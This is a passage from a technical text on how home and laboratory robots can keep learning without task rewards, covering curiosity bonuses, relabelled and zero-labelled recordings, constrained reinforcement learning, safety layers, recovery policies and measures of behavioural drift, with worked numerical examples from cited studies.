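Here ô is the predicted observation and o is the actual one. With a disagreement bonus, the developer trains several world models and rewards actions whose results the models predict differently. Learning progress, which Parisi and Kanan discuss, rewards a fall in prediction error instead of the error itself.

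Rewarding prediction error can leave a robot stuck in front of random noise. Suppose it can either open a drawer or watch a screen on which one pixel is randomly 0 or 1 with equal probability. The best prediction for the pixel is always 0.5, so the squared error stays at 0.25 however long the robot watches. The drawer gives a large error the first time and almost none after a few openings, so the robot returns to the screen and stays there. A novelty bonus can fail in the same way on a whole screen of static if every pattern counts as a new state. Rewarding disagreement between models or learning progress works better, because the disagreement shrinks as all the models approach 0.5, and learning progress ends when the error stops falling. In a home, the more worrying noise comes from things like broken glass, since the pieces never scatter the same way twice.

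In skill discovery, the robot instead learns to repeat changes it has already caused. Machado and Bowling (2016), in *Learning Purposeful Behaviour in the Absence of Rewards*, record how a list of features φ changes from one moment to the next. They then use singular value decomposition, a standard technique that groups features that change together, to find the main directions of change. Each direction e defines a reward:

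$$r_t = e^{\top}\big(\phi(s_t)-\phi(s_{t-1})\big)$$

In one example, an agent happens to leave a building, and the light, temperature and ground all change at once. The decomposition combines these changes into one direction, e, that roughly means "outside". If e gives each of the three features a weight of 0.58, a step that raises all of them by 1 produces an intrinsic reward of 1.74, while switching on a lamp, which raises only the light by 1, produces 0.58. The agent learns a policy for each direction, adds it to its available actions and explores again from further away.

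Machado and Bowling tested this only on a simulated ring of 4,096 positions. The decomposition doesn't determine which way along a direction is better, so the agent learns to move both ways. A kitchen robot that learned to fill a glass with this method would also learn to empty it, but wouldn't learn to do so only over the sink.

On real hardware, unguided exploration mostly wastes time. In *Continuously Improving Mobile Manipulation with Autonomous Real-World RL*, Mendonca, Panov and colleagues (2024) let four-legged Spot robots with arms practise in a fenced playpen. Robots that were free to move their bodies and arms anywhere made no meaningful progress even over long periods, and their arms could get stuck in the railings or hit the wall. The researchers then started every episode with finding and approaching or grasping the relevant object, gave the robots some basic task knowledge,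 and computed rewards from camera images. With these changes, success averaged about 80% over four tasks.

*PlayWorld* (Yin, Mei et al., 2026) replaces curiosity with instructions. A vision-language model proposes a task based on what is on the table, such as pushing or stacking an object, and a vision-language-action model (VLA) attempts it. Slight changes in wording vary the VLA's behaviour, and nobody has to design a reward. The system ran for up to eight hours without supervision. It restricted joint movements and instructed the robot to retrieve objects that drifted towards the edge of its reach. This play looks more suitable for a real robot than pure curiosity, because the proposed tasks resemble things that people might ask for.

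### Training only the world model

Yin and colleagues used 30 hours of this play to train only a world model. As in *Juno*, missed grasps can improve the model's predictions without harming the policy, because the robot doesn't imitate them.

Models trained on human demonstrations often predicted success where the real robot failed, because demonstrations contain few failures. The model trained on play did better. Yin and colleagues ran 18 policies in this model and on the real robot, and the success rates had a correlation of 0.88. They then improved a policy inside the model, using a reward for progress learned from a small number of demonstrations, which raised the success rate on the real robot by up to 65% over the original policy. When they did the same inside a model trained on demonstrations, the policy exploited the model's errors and its success rate on the real robot fell.

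Other projects need even less data. *World Action Planner* (2026) adapts a world model to a real robot using only ten failed attempts, after which the model can generate images of a can being placed correctly. *WorldPlanner* (2025) learns a world model and a reward model from a few hours of play and uses them to plan new tasks on real hardware.

The main risk is that the model can be wrong about situations missing from the recordings, and a policy or planner that searches for high rewards will tend to find those errors. Yin and colleagues say that their model still hallucinates, and they haven't used it outside a controlled laboratory. A developer can also use unlabelled recordings to train only the policy's image encoder. Unlike PAD's live updates, doing this offline leaves time to test the whole policy before deploying it.

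### Treating the outcome as the goal

A developer can also relabel a recording with what the robot actually achieved. If the robot tried to put a cup on the shelf but left it on the counter, the recording is a successful example of putting a cup on the counter. More generally, Yu, Shevchuk and colleagues (2019) note in *Unsupervised Visuomotor Control through Distributional Planning Networks* that any sequence of actions, even a random one, is optimal if the only goal is to reach the state where it ended.

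One method uses experience that carries no reward to learn a measure of distance between images. Comparing pixels works badly because a change of lighting can alter every pixel even when no object has moved. The method trains a network to learn features in which planning towards the final image of a recorded sequence recovers the actions that led there. It then discards the planner and keeps the features. A person supplies a photograph of the desired result, and the distance in these features between the robot's current camera image and the photograph provides the reward for ordinary reinforcement learning. The method learned reaching, pushing and rope handling, including two tasks on real robots.

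Relabelling doesn't need a human verdict, but it takes into account only where the attempt ended. If the arm swings a kettle past a child's face and then sets it down neatly, the relabelled recording counts as a perfect example of moving a kettle. A picture of the end state also can't capture some goals, such as keeping a tray level while carrying it to a table.

### Why zero can be a good wrong answer

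For a particular task, the developer could use a learned scorer to label all the unrewarded experience. In *How to Leverage Unlabeled Data in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2022) tried a cruder method. They gave every unlabelled step a reward of zero, the lowest in the task, even when the robot had succeeded.

Robots can learn from recordings without reward labels if the missing rewards are set to zero. If a person labels a random fifth of the recordings, an action whose true reward is r has an average reward of r/5 in the stored data. Dividing every reward by five doesn't change which policy is best, and the extra recordings give a more accurate estimate of what each action leads to. Yu, Kumar and colleagues show more generally that the error from having too little data can grow with the square of the task's length, while the error from wrong rewards grows only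 in proportion to the length, so long tasks benefit most from the extra recordings.

By contrast, counting unseen rewards as zero did harm in the simulated plant-watering room, because rewards were unseen only when the robot didn't ask for them, and zero wasn't the lowest reward.

Yu, Kumar and colleagues tested several combinations of data on a simulated one-legged hopper, where a score of about 100 matches an expert. Each combination had 10,000 labelled steps and about a million unlabelled ones.

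| Labelled data | Unlabelled data | Labelled data only | All data, zeros for unlabelled | All data, true rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | Random | 77.1 | 78.8 | 86.1 |
| Expert | Mediocre | 77.1 | 64.8 | 64.6 |
| Mediocre | Random | 28.7 | 9.9 | 38.9 |
| Random | Expert | 9.6 | 95.9 | 102.8 |

Adding mediocre recordings to expert ones lowered the score, and using the true rewards instead of zero rewards did no better, so the zeros were not the cause. With mediocre labelled data and random unlabelled data, the zeros were clearly the problem. The jump from 9.6 to 95.9 was probably due largely to imitation. Offline reinforcement learning, which trains on stored data without further attempts, usually penalises a policy for straying from the behaviour in that data, and an expert had produced nearly all the data in that experiment. If the unlabelled recordings contain bad habits, the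 same penalty will tend to preserve them.

Selecting which unlabelled steps to use can improve results. When Yu, Kumar and colleagues kept only the steps whose estimated value was high compared with the labelled data, the two poor results in the table rose from 64.8 to 78.1 and from 9.9 to 33.2. On ten simulated tasks with camera images, average success was 60.8% with labelled data only, 67.3% when unlabelled data was added with rewards of zero, and 75.0% when the added data was also selected this way.

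Filling in missing rewards with zeros also worked better than using learned rewards in several tests. In a simulated maze, the score was 82.7 with zeros and 0.0 with a learned reward. Yu, Kumar and colleagues point out that zero is the lowest possible reward, so it can never make an action look better than it is. A learned reward can overrate some actions, and training then favours them.

### Ten stored episodes

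Suppose a robot has tried ten times to put a cup on a shelf, gripping the handle five times and the rim five times. A person watched two of the handle attempts and labelled both as successes. Nobody watched the other eight attempts, three of which succeeded.

The software estimates each grip's success rate as the average of its labels. We assume that the scorer recognises every real success and wrongly accepts each failure with an independent 10% probability. The table shows the average results for two possible distributions of the three unseen successes.

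| | Grip | True success rate | Estimate with zeros | Estimate with the scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two unseen successes used the handle, one the rim | Handle | 80% | 40% | 82% |
| | Rim | 20% | 0% | 28% |
| All three unseen successes used the rim | Handle | 40% | 40% | 46% |
| | Rim | 60% | 0% | 64% |

Zero-labelling produces the same numbers in both situations and always favours the handle. In the first situation that is the right choice, although both estimates are too low. In the second, the robot gives up its better grip because nobody happened to watch the robot use it. The scorer usually ranks the grips correctly in both situations. In the second, it rates them equally about 20% of the time and reverses their order about 2% of the time.

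If the policy instead copies the attempts labelled as successes, zero-labelling gives it two examples, both real successes. The scorer gives it 5.5 on average, with a 41% chance that at least one is a failure. It is optimistic to assume that the scorer's errors are independent, since scorers tend to repeat the same mistake. But the episodes are stored, so a person can watch the three or four unseen attempts that the scorer accepted before the robot learns from any of them.

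### Learning from a robot's own mixed record

In *Learning from Mixed-Quality Deployment Experience for Robot Manipulation*, Ren, Yan and colleagues (2026) train on recordings of both successes and failures from robots in use. The method needs no human corrections, but each attempt must be labeled a success or failure. A value network, or critic, learns from these labels to rate short sequences of actions. The method marks the top 40% of sequences as good and the bottom 40% as poor, leaves the rest unmarked, and uses the marks much as Recap uses its positive and negative labels. When the robot is running, the policy generates 12 sequences and the critic selects one.

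With 500 recorded attempts per task, the success rate for fitting a nut over a peg in simulation rose from 78.8% to 93.2%. With 50 recorded attempts per task, a real Franka arm succeeded at moving a spoon in 21 of 25 trials, up from 16. This second improvement is encouraging but could be due to chance.

When Ren and colleagues trained a policy on demonstrations and 100 successful attempts, its success rate on the nut task was 77.6%, slightly below that of the starting policy. Adding 50 failed attempts raised the rate to 88.0%, because the critic needs examples of what goes wrong.

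They also ran a comparison that resembles zero-labelling, marking all of the robot's own attempts as poor and only human demonstrations as good. The robot then succeeded at the nut task 85.6% of the time, against 88.0% with marks based on the true outcomes. Marking every attempt as poor again reduced success only slightly, but it may not have helped much either, since just training longer on the demonstrations gave 84.0%.

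The part of the recordings that carries no reward was useful for training critics. On a simulated task of moving objects between two arms, Ren and colleagues kept the policy frozen and let different critics choose among 16 proposals. An ordinary critic cut success from 84.0% to 58.8%, presumably because more proposals gave it more chances to pick one it overrated. A critic that had also learned to predict the next camera image reached 76.4%, which was much better but still below the success rate without a critic.

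### What storage makes possible

When a robot learns from each new image immediately, as PAD does, nobody can inspect the image before it affects the robot's behaviour. With stored recordings, the developer can remove some and have people check others before training a candidate update. If the candidate has a fault, the developer can retrain it without a suspect batch and see whether the fault disappears. To do that after live learning, the developer would need every image in its original order.

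Storing recordings doesn't by itself ensure that they are checked before they are used for training. *Learning while Deploying* mixes new recordings from its fleet with older stored ones, updates the policy and sends it back to the robots. In a loop like this, the time between a recording's arrival and its use in training limits how thoroughly it can be checked.

Unsafe successes are easy to miss because an outcome label doesn't show how the robot achieved the result. *Beyond Success* (2025) addresses implicit task requirements that are often overlooked in mixed-quality demonstrations. Common training choices can make the problem worse. Ren and colleagues give a reward of 1 at the end of a successful attempt and discount it by 1% per step. A success 100 steps away is then worth about 0.37 and one 200 steps away about 0.13, so training favors hurrying, even next to a person. A developer can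 search the logs for high speeds, large forces and small distances to people, and keep those attempts out of the examples the policy imitates. The world model's training data should usually still include them, because otherwise the model may predict that collisions end well.

The developer should remove **private material** from recordings before any training, including training of the world model and the encoder. A camera in a home records visitors, letters and medicine labels, and a world model that generates images might reproduce some of this.

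**Planted data** is material that someone arranges so that the robot learns the wrong thing. The damage it can do depends on the labelling. Goal relabelling treats every recorded motion as a correct way to reach its end state, so a planted motion becomes an example the robot learns from. With zero-labelling, planted recordings can only make an action look worse, but this can still mislead the robot. In the cup example, ten extra unlabelled handle grips would lower the handle's estimate from 40% to 13%, and a worse grip might then have the higher estimate. Limiting how much any one household or robot contributes to an update makes it harder for planted data to have these effects.

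The developer can filter reliably only if each recording comes with a record of its origin.

| What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Robot, camera calibration and recent repairs | A changed lens and slipping wheels can produce the same prediction error |
| Policy version, and whether a person was in control | Human corrections and the robot's own attempts need different treatment |
| Time, place, instruction and consent | The same motion can be right for one instruction and wrong for another, and consent can end |
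| Source of the label: a person, a named version of a scorer, or nobody | A faulty scorer's labels have to be found and replaced |
| Filters applied, and a digital fingerprint of the file | They show what was removed and whether anyone altered the recording later |
| Every candidate update that used the recording | A developer can find which policies a bad or withdrawn recording affected |

A stored label of zero could mean that an attempt failed or that nobody checked, and after a few months no one will remember which. The developer should therefore store a missing label as missing and fill in the zero only during training, so that a person can still add the true label later.

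## Keeping the robot within safe limits while it learns

Limits on what the robot does have to work from its first attempt, because a collision, unlike a wrong label, can't be corrected later. These limits don't require a task reward, because the robot can measure the force at its wrist, the speed of its arm and the distance to the nearest person, even though it can't sense whether its owner likes where it put the glasses. A developer can also mark the stairs as forbidden on its map.

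### A budget for harm

Researchers usually write such limits as a constrained Markov decision process. It adds a cost c to the standard model, for example 1 for each collision and 0 otherwise, and requires the learner to solve

$$\max_{\pi}\; J(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} c(s_t,a_t)\right]\le b$$

J is the objective that the policy π should improve, T is the number of steps in a run, and b is the cost budget. In most research J is the expected task reward, but it can also be a proxy objective, so the method suits a robot that receives no reward signal. Because the cost has its own budget, a higher J can't offset extra collisions.

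The bound applies to the average over many runs, so a single run can exceed it. If b is 0.1 collisions per run, a robot that collides once in every ten runs meets the bound, and so does one that collides ten times in one run and never in the other 99. If each run independently has a 10% chance of a collision, the chance of at least one in 30 runs is 96%. The bound also counts bumping a sofa the same as bumping a child, unless the developer gives them different costs. Limiting the average is reasonable for scuffed furniture, but protecting people requires a rule that applies to every command.

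### A safety layer and its braking rule

A fixed safety layer is software between the policy and the motors that enforces such a rule:

1. The policy proposes a command.
2. The layer reads the distance sensors and calculates where the robot would come to a stop.
3. If that point is too close to a person, the layer substitutes the nearest command that keeps the required distance.
4. The robot carries out the permitted command, and the software records both commands.

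*ActSafe* (As, Sukhija et al., 2024) notes that developers can add a layer like this to any existing learning method, but the layer can make exploration arbitrarily bad. If the layer blocks every approach to a shelf, for example, the robot never finds out which approaches would have been safe.

Suppose a wheeled robot is 1.2 metres from a person and must stop at least 0.2 metres away, which leaves D = 1 metre. It travels at speed v for a reaction time t before it brakes at rate a, so the rule is

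$$v\,t+\frac{v^2}{2a}\le D,\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad v_{\max}=-at+\sqrt{a^2t^2+2aD}$$

With a reaction time of 0.2 seconds and braking at 2 m/s², the permitted speed is 1.64 m/s. If the policy outputs 2 m/s, the layer reduces it to 1.64 m/s.

Now suppose the robot weighs 40 kg, its motors can brake with at most 80 newtons, and it picks up 40 kg of bottled water. The same force now slows it at only 1 m/s². The layer still permits 1.64 m/s, but the robot needs 1.67 metres to stop and hits the person at about 1 m/s. The correct limit with the load is 1.23 m/s.

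| Permitted speed | Braking at 2 m/s² | Braking at 1 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| The person stands still | 1.64 m/s | 1.23 m/s |
| The person walks towards the robot at 1 m/s | 0.87 m/s | 0.54 m/s |

Learning can make a safety layer's calculations wrong without changing the layer itself. If a robot learns to carry two crates at a time to save trips, the braking rate used by the layer is no longer correct. The simplest remedy is to base the calculations on the heaviest load the robot can lift and the most slippery floor it will meet, although the robot will then usually move more slowly than it needs to.

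### A recovery policy for a legged robot

Stopping is not always safe, because a robot balancing on two legs falls over if its motors stop. It needs a second policy that can bring it back to a stable position. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Legged Locomotion*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) built such a policy for the Unitree A1, a four-legged robot weighing 12.7 kg.

They defined a "safety trigger set" of states in which the robot is close to falling but can still recover. For the A1, it covers any state in which the body is lower than 20 cm or higher than 30 cm, tilts by more than about 15 degrees, moves sideways faster than 0.5 m/s, or rolls too quickly. The robot's own sensors supply all of these measurements. The software works as follows:

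1. The learner policy controls the robot until the robot enters the trigger set.
2. The recovery policy takes over and steadies the body.
3. A simplified physics model predicts what would happen over the next few steps if the learner took back control.
4. If none of the predicted states is in the trigger set, the learner takes over again.
5. The software stores the learner's proposed action with a penalty of 1 for every step on which the recovery policy was in control.

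In a simulated "catwalk", where the robot walks with its left and right feet close together, looking further ahead prevented falls but left the learner in control less often.

| Method | Falls | Uses of the recovery policy | Final reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prediction before handing back | 551 | 106,280 | 1,517 |
| Prediction over 0.16 seconds | 335 | 116,155 | 1,575 |
| Prediction over 0.32 seconds | 204 | 194,198 | 1,433 |
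| Recovery RL, an earlier method | 603 | 485,633 | 894 |

The 335 falls amount to about 2.5% of the training runs. A stricter set of triggers, which halved the permitted sideways speed and roll rate, reduced the number of falls to 275 but also lowered the reward to 677.

Yang reports in *Learning Locomotion Skills Safely in the Real World* (2022) that the real A1 learned an energy-saving walk in 45 minutes and the catwalk in 29 minutes, both without a fall. It fell four times during 28 minutes of practising balancing on two legs. These results are impressive for a robot that falls so easily, but they cover less than two hours of practice. The robot's computer couldn't run the prediction in step 3 fast enough, so the recovery policy kept control for one second each time it took over. The real trials therefore support the trigger set and the recovery policy but don't test the prediction.

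### Learned estimates of danger

The A1's designers could list the signs of a fall because they understood the physics of falling. When nobody can write such a list, a developer can train a safety critic, a network that estimates the total penalty that will follow an action. If the only penalty is 1 for the first safety violation, the estimate is the probability of a violation. The developer trains the critic on recorded runs. Some of these must contain violations, and those runs usually come from a simulator. On the robot, the software runs the critic on each proposed action and switches to a fallback policy when the estimate is too high.

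Recovery RL uses a critic in this way. Yang and colleagues trained the critic in simulation on data from a policy that deliberately sought out violations, so it overestimated the risk for a learner that wasn't seeking them. In the first round of catwalk training on the real robot, there were no falls with either method, but Recovery RL used the recovery policy on 75.6% of steps, against 6.8% with the trigger set. Recovery RL also had more falls in simulation, so its critic also missed some real dangers.

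Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, add a margin for the critic's ignorance. Their method, SOOPER, starts with a cautious policy that already meets the cost budget. The learner keeps control only while

$$C_{<t}+\gamma^t\,Q(s_t,a_t)<b$$

where C is the cost so far in the run, γ discounts later costs, and Q is a deliberately high estimate of the cost of taking the proposed action and then following the cautious policy. The estimate rises wherever the learned world model is uncertain. Suppose, leaving out the discount, that the budget is 10 and the robot has used 6. An action with a predicted cost of 2.5 and an uncertainty margin of 1 brings the total to 9.5, so the learner may take it. If the action is less familiar and the margin is 2, the total is 10.5 and the cautious policy takes over.

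In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) instead draw several models of the robot that all fit the data and require a policy to stay within the safety limit in every one. If the plausible braking rates for the loaded robot were 1, 1.5 and 2 m/s², the robot could go no faster than 1.23 m/s, the safe speed for the weakest brakes. Their proof can require a very large number of models, but they found far fewer were enough in practice.

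Both methods have proofs that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within budget in every episode. The proofs require prior knowledge, including at least one safe policy to start from. They also assume that the robot's dynamics, though unknown, stay the same, but continual learning is meant for settings where they can change.

### Slow and gentle practice

A developer can also make mistakes less harmful by reducing the robot's speed and force while it explores. A moving arm's kinetic energy is half its mass times the square of its speed, so a 4 kg arm carries 2 joules at 1 m/s but 0.125 joules at 0.25 m/s, which is 94% less. Limiting motor force also helps if the arm traps someone's hand against a table, because even a slow arm could keep pressing.

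Slow practice suits a robot that has no reward because the robot does not have to predict which actions are dangerous. But a slow arm can still push a glass off a counter, and recordings made at low speed may not show what happens at full speed. A robot that carries a cup of tea without spilling it at 0.25 m/s may spill it at 1 m/s. Raising the speed limit afterwards therefore puts the robot in a new situation, even if the room and the policy are the same.

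### Adapting a KUKA arm after simulation

In *Safe Continual Domain Adaptation after Sim2Real Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Josifovski, Gu and colleagues (2025) combined a safety critic with protection against forgetting. They first trained a policy in a simulator that randomly varied the joints' response and the sensor noise, then let it keep learning on a real KUKA arm.

The critic's role here is to guide the updates. If the average cost is clearly above the limit, the update only reduces cost. If it is clearly below, the update only increases reward. In between, the software combines the two gradients, and if they conflict, it first removes the part of each that works against the other. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), a method for limiting forgetting, then adds a penalty to the loss:

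$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i-\tilde\theta_i)^2$$

Here θ̃ holds the parameters from simulation and λ sets the strength of the penalty. F measures how strongly each parameter affected the policy's choice of actions in simulation, so the parameters that affected it most can change only a little.

In the first task, the arm had to reach a target and hold still, using two joints that could turn at up to 20 degrees per second. Touching a joint limit ended the attempt and counted as a safety violation. The arm practised on four targets in turn, with 100 attempts at each, under a cost limit ten times stricter than in simulation.

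With updates for reward alone, the arm got slightly closer to the targets but began to overshoot and hit the joint limits, and it didn't recover. Adding EWC didn't prevent this, so staying near a tested policy was not enough to keep the arm safe. With updates for both reward and safety, safety costs fell and stayed within the limit on average. Without EWC, the arm adapted faster to each new target but did worse on the others. The full method, which includes EWC, adapted more slowly but was the only one to beat the frozen policy over all four targets. The arm stayed safe partly by slowing down near a target or stopping short of it, which lowered the reward.

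The second task was to grasp a 5 cm box without hitting its stand. After 100 practice attempts with the box in one position, grasping success on the real arm rose from 20% to 60%, and the average penalty per step for collisions and joint limits fell from 0.1 to zero. These figures come from five training runs, so the success rates may represent as few as one successful grasp out of five before practice and three out of five after.

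The arm could compute its own reward because it had access to the target's position. Josifovski and colleagues also assume that any change in the real robot stays within the range the simulator covered, and their method can't detect a change outside that range. Before using the method on a home robot, a developer would have to replace the reward with a proxy and find another way to detect such changes.

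### Damaged legs and a coffee mug

*Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez et al., 2026) tested eight algorithms on larger changes, all in simulation. A two-legged "half-cheetah" had to run as fast as it could without exceeding 3.21 m/s. After every million steps, it lost a leg or got one back. A four-legged "ant" faced the same kind of test. A robot arm learned to close a faucet, press a button and shut a drawer, then repeated all three tasks. In each task, a coffee mug stood in the way, and the arm was not supposed to tip it.

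The table shows six of the algorithms. The cost is a running total that rises when the cheetah runs too fast or the mug tilts, so it measures the amount of violation, not the number of accidents. Forgetting compares how well the robot performs when it returns to a task with how well it performed when it last left that task, and higher is worse.

| Method | Cheetah: reward | Forgetting | Cost | Arm: success | Forgetting | Cost |
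|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, reward only | 2,079 | 0.24 | 7,368 | 89% | 0.44 | 112,210 |
| PPO with EWC | 2,037 | 0.24 | 6,423 | 88% | 0.37 | 130,253 |
| CPO, with a cost limit on every update | 1,536 | 0.59 | 496 | 85% | 0.56 | 68,818 |
| CPPO-PID, with a penalty that adjusts to the cost | 1,488 | 0.24 | 577 | 1% | −0.62 | 18,057 |
| Safe EWC, with EWC and cost subtracted from reward | 1,631 | 0.18 | 393 | 14% | 0.07 | 25,014 |
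| CF-EWC, with less protection for weights linked to violations | 2,067 | 0.22 | 6,294 | 79% | 0.51 | 126,259 |

On the cheetah, Safe EWC cut the safety cost by 95% compared with plain PPO and earned 22% less reward, a tradeoff many operators would accept. On the arm, the methods with the lowest costs hardly ever finished a task. An arm that barely moves tips few mugs and has little to forget, so its good scores for cost and forgetting are weaker evidence than they seem. The arm's costs also varied enormously between runs, so only the largest differences between methods deserve much weight.

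CF-EWC lets the network change the weights associated with earlier violations more freely. The idea was reasonable, but the method violated the safety constraints about as much as PPO with EWC. Making unsafe behaviour easier to unlearn is evidently not enough to teach the network safe behaviour.

The most worrying result for a deployed robot is that CPO's cost jumped when the arm switched from the faucet to the button, although the rule about the mug stayed the same. It jumped again when the button task came up a second time. Safe EWC avoided this jump but completed far fewer tasks. A robot may be most dangerous while it is adapting to a change, such as a failed joint or a different kitchen.

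Coursey and colleagues also tried moving Safe EWC's cost penalty from the reward to the loss. The cheetah's cost rose from 393 to 6,423, and the results match those of PPO with EWC to the last digit, which suggests that the penalty did nothing. A recorded cost added to a loss is a constant, so its gradient is zero. Coursey and colleagues suggest instead that the penalty was too weak compared with the other terms. Developers should check that a safety term changes behaviour, for example by making it very large and seeing whether the robot slows down.

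These experiments treated safety as a soft limit on average cost and signaled task changes to the algorithms. A home robot would have to detect changes itself, which is harder when they are gradual. Coursey and colleagues do, however, expect gradual changes to be easier to adapt to.

### Exploring within limits and without a task

Some methods need no task reward while the robot explores. ActSafe rewards the robot for visiting states where its world model is uncertain, and allows only policies that stay within the safety limit under every model that fits the data. As the data accumulate, fewer models fit, and more policies become acceptable. When given a task, the robot looks for the best acceptable policy.

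On a simulated pendulum and a simulated cart with a pole, ActSafe stayed within its safety limits during all ten episodes of exploration. A version that relied on its single best model broke the limits, so the caution about uncertainty prevented violations. ActSafe then scored somewhat lower on the task itself. For tasks with camera images, it first had 200,000 steps in which violations didn't count, because a network with random weights can't predict which actions are dangerous. After that, it had far fewer violations than the methods it was compared with, but still had some. A robot can't safely go through such a warm-up period in a home, so the developer would need a simulator or an enclosed test area.

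In theory, safety limits need not make reward-free exploration much slower. *Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-free RL* (Huang, Yang and Liang, 2022) starts from a baseline policy known to be safe. The robot stays close to the baseline until its model predicts the baseline's risk accurately. It then considers only policies whose estimated risk, plus possible error, leaves room for a few random actions, and chooses the one its model is most uncertain about. If the risk limit is 0.10 and the robot acts randomly with 1% probability at each of two steps, the estimate plus the error must stay below 0.08. For the two kinds of problem the paper analyses, the robot needs as many episodes as it would with unrestricted exploration, up to a constant factor. Users can also specify new forbidden outcomes along with the task, after exploration has finished.

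### When the limits fail

More data can make a safety estimate worse if the robot has changed since the data was collected. After a thousand trips with light loads, a model might put the braking rate between 1.95 and 2.05 m/s², but with the water on board the true rate is 1 m/s². The theoretical version of ActSafe keeps only models that fit all the data so far, so it would already have discarded the right one. A critic trained on those trips has the same problem, and its output may look normal. The robot can easily check the estimate by braking in an empty corridor after each change of load and comparing the stopping distance with the prediction. If it needs 1.4 metres to stop when the software predicted 1 metre, it should slow down before anyone investigates the cause.

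A learner can also come to rely on the override. Suppose a policy commands 2 m/s near people and the safety layer always reduces it. Unless training penalises that command, the policy has no incentive to change, and the robot is safe only while the layer works. If the person sensor then fails to detect someone, the layer allows the full 2 m/s. Yang and colleagues discourage this reliance by penalising each use of the recovery policy. SOOPER discourages it by ending simulated runs when the cautious policy would take over and crediting the learner only with what that policy would have earned. Yang and colleagues' penalty seems to have worked for the energy-saving walk, where use of the recovery policy fell from 20% of steps to almost none. In two-legged balancing, use fell only from 82.5% to 67.5%, so the robot still depended on the recovery policy.

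Overrides can also corrupt learning from inverse dynamics. If the policy commands a 1-metre move, the safety layer cuts it to half a metre, and the software logs only the original command, the error looks the same as one caused by a new lens or slipping wheels. The robot could then learn to double its distance readings, so that a person 1 metre away would seem to be 2 metres away. The log must therefore contain both the command the robot carried out, which inverse dynamics needs, and the one the learner proposed, which Yang and colleagues' method needs.

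Other harms never trigger a limit on movement. A robot can turn on a gas tap gently and slowly, with nobody nearby, and leave it on. It can put bleach in a drinking glass or lock a door that someone needs to use. A developer could in principle assign a cost to each of these harms, as Coursey and colleagues did for the mug. But they could read the mug's exact angle from their simulator, while a home robot would have to recognise an open tap from an image. This is the same perception problem that made the task reward unavailable.

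### Rules in plain language

Rules in ordinary words can cover some of these harms. The developer writes instructions such as "do not operate gas appliances" or "do not handle medicines", and a language model checks each proposed task against them before the robot starts. In a system like PlayWorld, a second model could do this check and reject practice tasks that break the rules. An owner can read the rules and add to them without programming.

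The filter checks only what the task description reveals. "Wipe the cooker" breaks no rule about gas, but the cloth may catch the tap and open it. The model may also fail to recognise a danger. Suppose a robot practises 100 tasks a night, 2% of the proposals are unsafe, and the filter catches 95% of those. On average, one unsafe task then gets through every ten nights, or about three a month, compared with 60 without the filter. That is still too many where one mistake could start a fire. A gas detector that closes the supply valve offers better protection there, because it works even if nobody foresaw how the tap might be opened.

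### What learning must not change

If a robot can adjust its own limits, an update may improve its objective by loosening them. The developer should therefore keep some components where no gradient step can change them, preferably on a separate controller.

| Component | What could go wrong if learning changed it | Who may change it |
|---|---|---|
| Stop button and the highest permitted force and speed | The robot could overpower or outrun every other protection | The developer, with new safety tests |
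| Distance sensing for the safety layer | An adapted camera encoder could misjudge how far away a person is | A technician, by recalibrating it |
| Assumed load, reaction time and braking rate | The layer could permit speeds at which the robot can't stop in time | The robot may make them more cautious, but only a person may relax them |
| Recovery policy and its trigger set | The robot could call for help too late for the recovery policy to work | The developer, who tests the two together |
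| Definitions of cost, budgets and forbidden areas | The measured cost could fall while the harm stays the same | The developer, or the owner for stricter household rules |
| Log of proposed and executed commands | Nobody could tell how often the robot needed an override | Nobody |

A safety critic may keep learning if it can only add restrictions. If the fixed layer permits 1.2 m/s, the robot moves at 0.8 m/s when the critic outputs 0.8 m/s, but stays at 1.2 m/s when the critic outputs 2 m/s. An error in the critic can make the robot slow or useless, but it can't make the robot exceed a limit that people have tested.

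## How behaviour drifts and how to measure it

A robot can stay within every force, speed and distance limit and still drift from the behaviour that engineers tested. It may start leaving glasses near the edge of the shelf, or need three attempts to open a drawer that used to take one.

Behaviour can drift for several reasons. The proxy objective may stop matching the task, as when slipping wheels produced the same prediction error as a new lens. The data may contain too little information to determine the parameters. The network may forget old skills or lose its ability to learn new ones. Changes in the robot's behaviour also change the recordings used for the next update.

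### Drift without a single mistake

That last kind of feedback can change a policy even if every recording is correct. Suppose a robot picks up 90% of cups by the handle and 10% by the rim, and both grips work equally well. Every night, the software retrains the policy to reproduce the mix of grips in that day's 50 recordings. If Monday's recordings happen to include three rim grips instead of the expected five, the policy uses the rim 6% of the time on Tuesday, and the number of rim grips in Tuesday's recordings varies around 6% instead of 10%.

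The share of each grip drifts at random until only one grip is left, which takes about a month on average. The handle grip has a 90% chance of being the one left, and the rim grip has a 10% chance. The success rate stays the same, so the loss becomes visible only when somebody hands the robot a cup with a broken handle. Keeping older recordings in the training data slows the drift, and always including a fixed set of them prevents the rare grip from disappearing.

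### An arm that holds still

Adaptive control is the branch of engineering in which a controller adjusts its own parameters while it runs. Its simplest examples show how uninformative data cause drift.

Suppose an arm has to hold a position while a stiff cable drags it 0.1 cm to one side at every step. Let x be its distance from the target in centimetres and u the command. One unit of command really moves the arm θ = 1 cm, but the controller only has an estimate, θ̂. It commands whatever movement should bring the arm back to the target:

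$$x_{t+1}=x_t+\theta u_t+0.1,\qquad u_t=-\frac{x_t}{\hat\theta_t}$$

After each step, the controller compares the actual movement with the predicted one and takes a gradient step to reduce the squared error:

$$e_t=(x_{t+1}-x_t)-\hat\theta_t u_t,\qquad \hat\theta_{t+1}=\hat\theta_t+\eta\,u_t e_t$$

The arm soon comes to rest where the command exactly cancels the cable, so u = −0.1 and nothing moves. The controller had predicted a movement of −0.1θ̂, so the error is 0.1θ̂, and the estimate changes as follows:

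$$\hat\theta_{t+1}=(1-0.01\,\eta)\,\hat\theta_t$$

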